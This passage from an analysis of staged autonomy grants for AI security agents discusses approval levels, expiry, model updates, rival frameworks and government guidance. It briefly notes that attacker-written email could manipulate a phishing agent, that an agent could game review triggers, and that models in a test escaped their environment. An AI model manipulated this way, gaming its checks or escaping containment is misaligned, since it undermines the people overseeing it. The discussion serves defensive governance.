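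By this test, cutting a hospital server off the network is a write, while quarantining one suspicious attachment is a delete. The classes reflect how a team can undo an action, not how much harm it does in the meantime, so *C*, the cost of a mistake, can vary enormously within a class. A team that writes only "write: level 3" has therefore probably granted far more authority than it intended. Zeltser recommends weighing the possible damage separately and writing limits into the grant, such as isolating no more than five workstations per incident.

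### A row for an agent that removes phishing

Suppose a company has an agent that finds phishing emails in employees' mailboxes and removes them. A complete row might look like this, with invented values:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Remove phishing emails from mailboxes, starting when an employee reports one |
| Autonomy | Read: level 4, to search mailboxes for copies. Delete: level 2, to move copies to a quarantine. Send: level 1, to draft a reply to the employee |
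| Accountable person | Head of email security |
| Gate | An analyst approves each removal, and an administrator can restore a message for 30 days |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent removes a genuine message and nobody notices within 30 days. Employees get a weekly list of the messages removed from their mailboxes |
| Events that reopen the decision | At least 300 removals in a quarter without a mistake: consider level 3 for deletion, up to 20 copies per reported email. Two genuine messages removed in a quarter: return to level 2. New model or version: review every grant |
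| Expiry | March 31 |

In the first quarter, analysts approve all 320 removals the agent proposes, and nobody later finds a genuine message among them. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent's error rate is probably below about 1%. The head of email security raises deletion to level 3. Under Zeltser's rules, only the accountable person may raise the level, however good the agent's record is.

One night in the second quarter, an employee reports an email that leads to a fake login page at 11:40 p.m. The agent finds 12 copies of the email and quarantines them within a minute. Previously, they would have stayed in the mailboxes until morning. But in the same quarter, the agent removes two genuine emails, a supplier's invoice and a notice about employee benefits.

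An administrator restores the two messages, which repairs the mistakes but leaves the grant unchanged. The head of email security also has to return deletion to level 2 and make sure somebody changes the agent's permissions. The agent can still search mailboxes without approval.

The limit of 20 copies matters because attackers write much of what this agent reads. When an agent reads untrusted content, Zeltser advises either keeping actions with serious consequences at level 2 or below or narrowing the grant. Even under the narrow grant, an attacker might trick the agent into removing a bank's fraud warning from a single mailbox. The team could exclude messages from the bank if its software can tell a genuine sender from a forged one.

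The two-message trigger comes from Zeltser's summary. Its weakness is that it counts mistakes without adjusting for how much work the agent does, so a less accurate agent can be much more likely to keep its autonomy. At a large company, an agent that removes 4,000 messages a quarter and is wrong 0.1% of the time has about a 91% chance of making at least two mistakes. At a small company, an agent that removes 40 messages and is wrong 2% of the time has about a 19% chance.

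A count of mistakes still makes sense as a limit on total harm, but it leaves out the benefit. Suppose each phishing email removed without waiting for approval saves $10 on average and each wrong removal costs $200. A quarter with 318 correct removals and two mistakes then saves $3,180 and costs $400. Requiring approval again after those two mistakes would lose more than it saved, so the team might do better to review the grant when the limit is reached than to demote the agent automatically.

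The triggers in this row also don't count phishing emails that the agent left in place, so an agent could avoid the triggers by removing only the most obvious phishing. The team should add another trigger, such as three confirmed phishing emails in a quarter that the agent had judged genuine.

### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date reopens the decision to grant authority even if nobody notices an event that should have triggered a review. Security teams already put end dates on policy exceptions, and Zeltser applies the same practice to agents. The default period can match the schedule of a review that the organization already holds, such as an annual one, with shorter periods where a mistake could do more damage.

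When a row expires, every grant above level 2, including those for reading, drops to level 2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. If nobody renewed the phishing row by March 31, analysts would have to approve each mailbox search as well as each removal. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to make people renew on time.

An expired grant could help an intruder by delaying containment. Suppose the grant for isolating laptops expires at midnight on a Friday while its owner is on holiday. Every isolation that weekend would then wait for approval, perhaps until Monday. A team could avoid this by setting grants to expire on weekday mornings, warning the owner a month ahead and naming a deputy who can renew them.

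If the expiry date exists only in the table and no software enforces it, the agent keeps acting under a grant that nobody has renewed, which is easy to miss. Zeltser suggests tracking overdue renewals and renewals for which the owner recorded no evidence. A manager with 30 rows due in the same week might renew them all in an afternoon, so spreading the dates over the year would help.

### When the vendor changes the model

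A significant change to the agent's model or version also reopens the row, because the agent earned its autonomy with the previous one. The two models in the SOCpilot experiment reacted in opposite ways to the same added rules, so a new model could mishandle instructions that worked well with the old one.

This rule can delay or prevent promotion. If promotion takes a clean quarter and the vendor releases a significant update every six weeks, an agent that must start again after each update will never leave approval mode. With an update every six months, it would spend about half its time there.

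Reviewing the grants takes time even if none of them changes. Suppose the same model runs the agents in 12 rows, and each row takes three hours to check. Each model update then requires 36 hours of review. Monthly updates would require 432 hours a year, about a quarter of one analyst's working time.

But the team can reopen the decision without demoting the agent. It could run the old and new versions on the same saved emails and keep the grant if their results almost always match. If the vendor supports the old version for another three months, the new one could run in shadow mode during that time while the old one keeps removing phishing. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends that developers make it possible to return to a version known to behave well, which would also help if the new version failed after release.

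A team needs its vendor to tell it about updates, because it can't reopen a row over a change it doesn't know about. Many agents run as online services that the vendor can change at any time. Zeltser does not define a "significant" change, so a team should agree with its vendor on which changes require notice. Adding a data source or rewriting the agent's instructions may affect its decisions as much as a new model would.

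### What other proposals accept as evidence

Two other proposals from 2026 widen authority in stages. Filar, head of AI at Sublime Security, presented *Trust, Then Autonomy* in May. SACR, a security market research firm, set out a model called Trusted Security Response Operations in its *AI SOC Technoscope Series* in July.

| Proposal | Evidence before authority widens | Numerical requirement |
|---|---|---|
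| Zeltser | The agent's record in that workflow, such as a quarter of accurate isolations | Only illustrative examples |
| Filar | Results in the customer's own environment, including the catch rate, the false positive rate and reasons for decisions | None |
| SACR | A record for each action, including decision accuracy, wrong actions, reversals and verified outcomes | None, because the buyer sets the thresholds |

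Filar also uses five levels, but some of the names mean different things than they do in Zeltser's scheme. At Zeltser's "supervised" level, a person approves every action in advance, while at Filar's, the agent acts within set boundaries and people review its actions later. A buyer who hears that a product is "supervised" should ask when the supervision happens.

Filar wants customers to start with approval for every action and to move beyond that only as they gather evidence from their own environment. Requiring a catch rate is useful because it accounts for missed attacks, which a record of wrong actions leaves out. Filar also requires a reason for every decision. Reasons help a reviewer find errors, but a plausible reason can hide an error, as in Bono's phishing experiment.

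According to Filar, the most mature vendors can show how their performance relative to human analysts has changed over 18 months. A vendor may change its model several times in that period, so this record is good evidence that the vendor knows how to test and improve its product, but weaker evidence about the version the customer is about to install.

SACR is stricter about what counts as a successful action. When the agent tells a security product to isolate a computer, the team has to confirm that the computer is isolated, not just that the product reported success. SACR also rejects pilots that end after a set time or number of cases unless the cases are varied enough. The cases should include harmless oddities, incomplete evidence and incidents that involve several departments. Handling 500 routine phishing emails correctly is little evidence that an agent should be allowed to disable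 an administrator's account.

SACR's four stages are advisory, approval-bounded, policy-bounded and proven authority. The riskiest step comes at the policy-bounded stage, when the agent starts acting without individual approval, but SACR requires a record of staying within accepted limits over time only at the later, proven stage. SACR calls for validation before an action such as isolating a computer becomes policy-bounded, but it does not specify how much. It also accepts that some high-impact actions may always need approval.

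Both proposals come from people with a stake in how customers choose products. Sublime sells AI agents for email security, and its full guide explains how to evaluate those agents within the framework. Filar's advice is still sound that no AI should have full autonomy on arrival, whatever the vendor promises. It also gives customers a reason to question Sublime's own claims. SACR interviewed 20 security leaders and practitioners, but it also took briefings from 23 vendors and ranks vendors in the second part of its report, so it gains influence if buyers adopt its terms. Zeltser's proposal is less closely tied to a product, although SANS, which published the summary, sells AI security training.

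### Government advice on staged deployment

In 2026, joint guidance from government cyber agencies in Australia and its four partner countries similarly recommended phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy increase gradually. It advised organizations to keep evaluating the agent to decide when to widen or reduce its authority. Under the guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

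The guidance sets no passing score, minimum number of cases or length of trial. It also concedes that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Those gaps make evaluations an awkward basis for deciding when to give agents more authority, and they help explain why the agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks for now.

In separate, more specific advice for defenders on May 27, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that autonomous actions should be narrow, pre-approved and reversible. It said teams should test AI tools in their own environment before using them, under realistic conditions such as noisy data and malicious activity, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. It also advised teams to practice defending the network when the AI tool has failed.

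However, the same advice calls for human approval of any "high impact or state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state but is narrow and reversible, so a team could read the advice as either allowing or forbidding automatic isolation. Elsewhere, the directorate accepts running several response workflows at machine speed if people oversee the high-impact decisions, which suggests that it would allow automatic isolation for an ordinary laptop.

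In July the Australian Signals Directorate repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI models, with their usual safeguards off, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Few security agents could do that, but the incident is a reason to reconsider a grant of authority when a much more capable model arrives, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

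The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises starting with tightly bounded pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It also advises that, before deployment, a team should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Zeltser's table has one column for the accountable person, so a team following this advice would have to add some of the other names. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports interim advice from August that organizations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they will accept. This is close to an expiry date, but it sets no interval for reassessment and no consequence if nobody does it.

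*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST (the US national standards institute), CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices in October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices are more useful for planning how to withdraw authority in an emergency than for deciding when to grant it.

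### Policies without measurements

Many organizations have no written rules to start from. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% use it informally without a policy. Another 13% would like to use it but have not started. The survey's 536 responses came from IT and security professionals at organizations that were using AI or planning to.

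The most common tasks in the survey were analyzing logs, explaining threats and writing code, so the 39% is not a count of agents acting without rules. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot has given it no authority to isolate anything. The survey had a commercial sponsor, Backslash Security, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Still, a team with no chatbot policy is unlikely to have a careful policy for agents.

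A written policy may also have no effect on anyone's work. In the same survey, 36% of practitioners said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 50% of the 57 senior leaders who answered a separate questionnaire. The two groups may not come from the same organizations, so the gap is only suggestive.

A team that wants to use Zeltser's table might not have the performance record to fill it in. Only 25% of practitioners said their organization tracked the share of real threats that its AI caught, and 37% tracked precision. Time and cost savings were the most common measure, at 45%. A team that measures only hours saved can fill in the owner and the expiry date, but it will have little evidence for renewing the grant when it expires.

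The proposals reasonably let each team choose its own threshold, since a wrong isolation does more harm at a hospital than at a small accounting firm, but they could explain how to choose one. The earlier formula, *C* / (*C* + *L*), gives a starting point, with a separate threshold for each kind of machine. The row could then list how many cases the team needs before it believes the agent meets that threshold. A "clean quarter" might include enough laptop isolations, but it would provide almost no evidence about servers, which come up far less often.

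None of the three proposals comes with results from teams that have used it. Most of the metrics Zeltser suggests concern upkeep, such as whether owners renew on time and whether the recorded grants match the actual permissions. These can show that a team maintains its table, but not that the table reduces wrongful isolations or missed attacks. A managed security provider could test this by introducing the table for a random half of its customers, then comparing the two groups on both kinds of error and on the time taken to withdraw authority after a failure.
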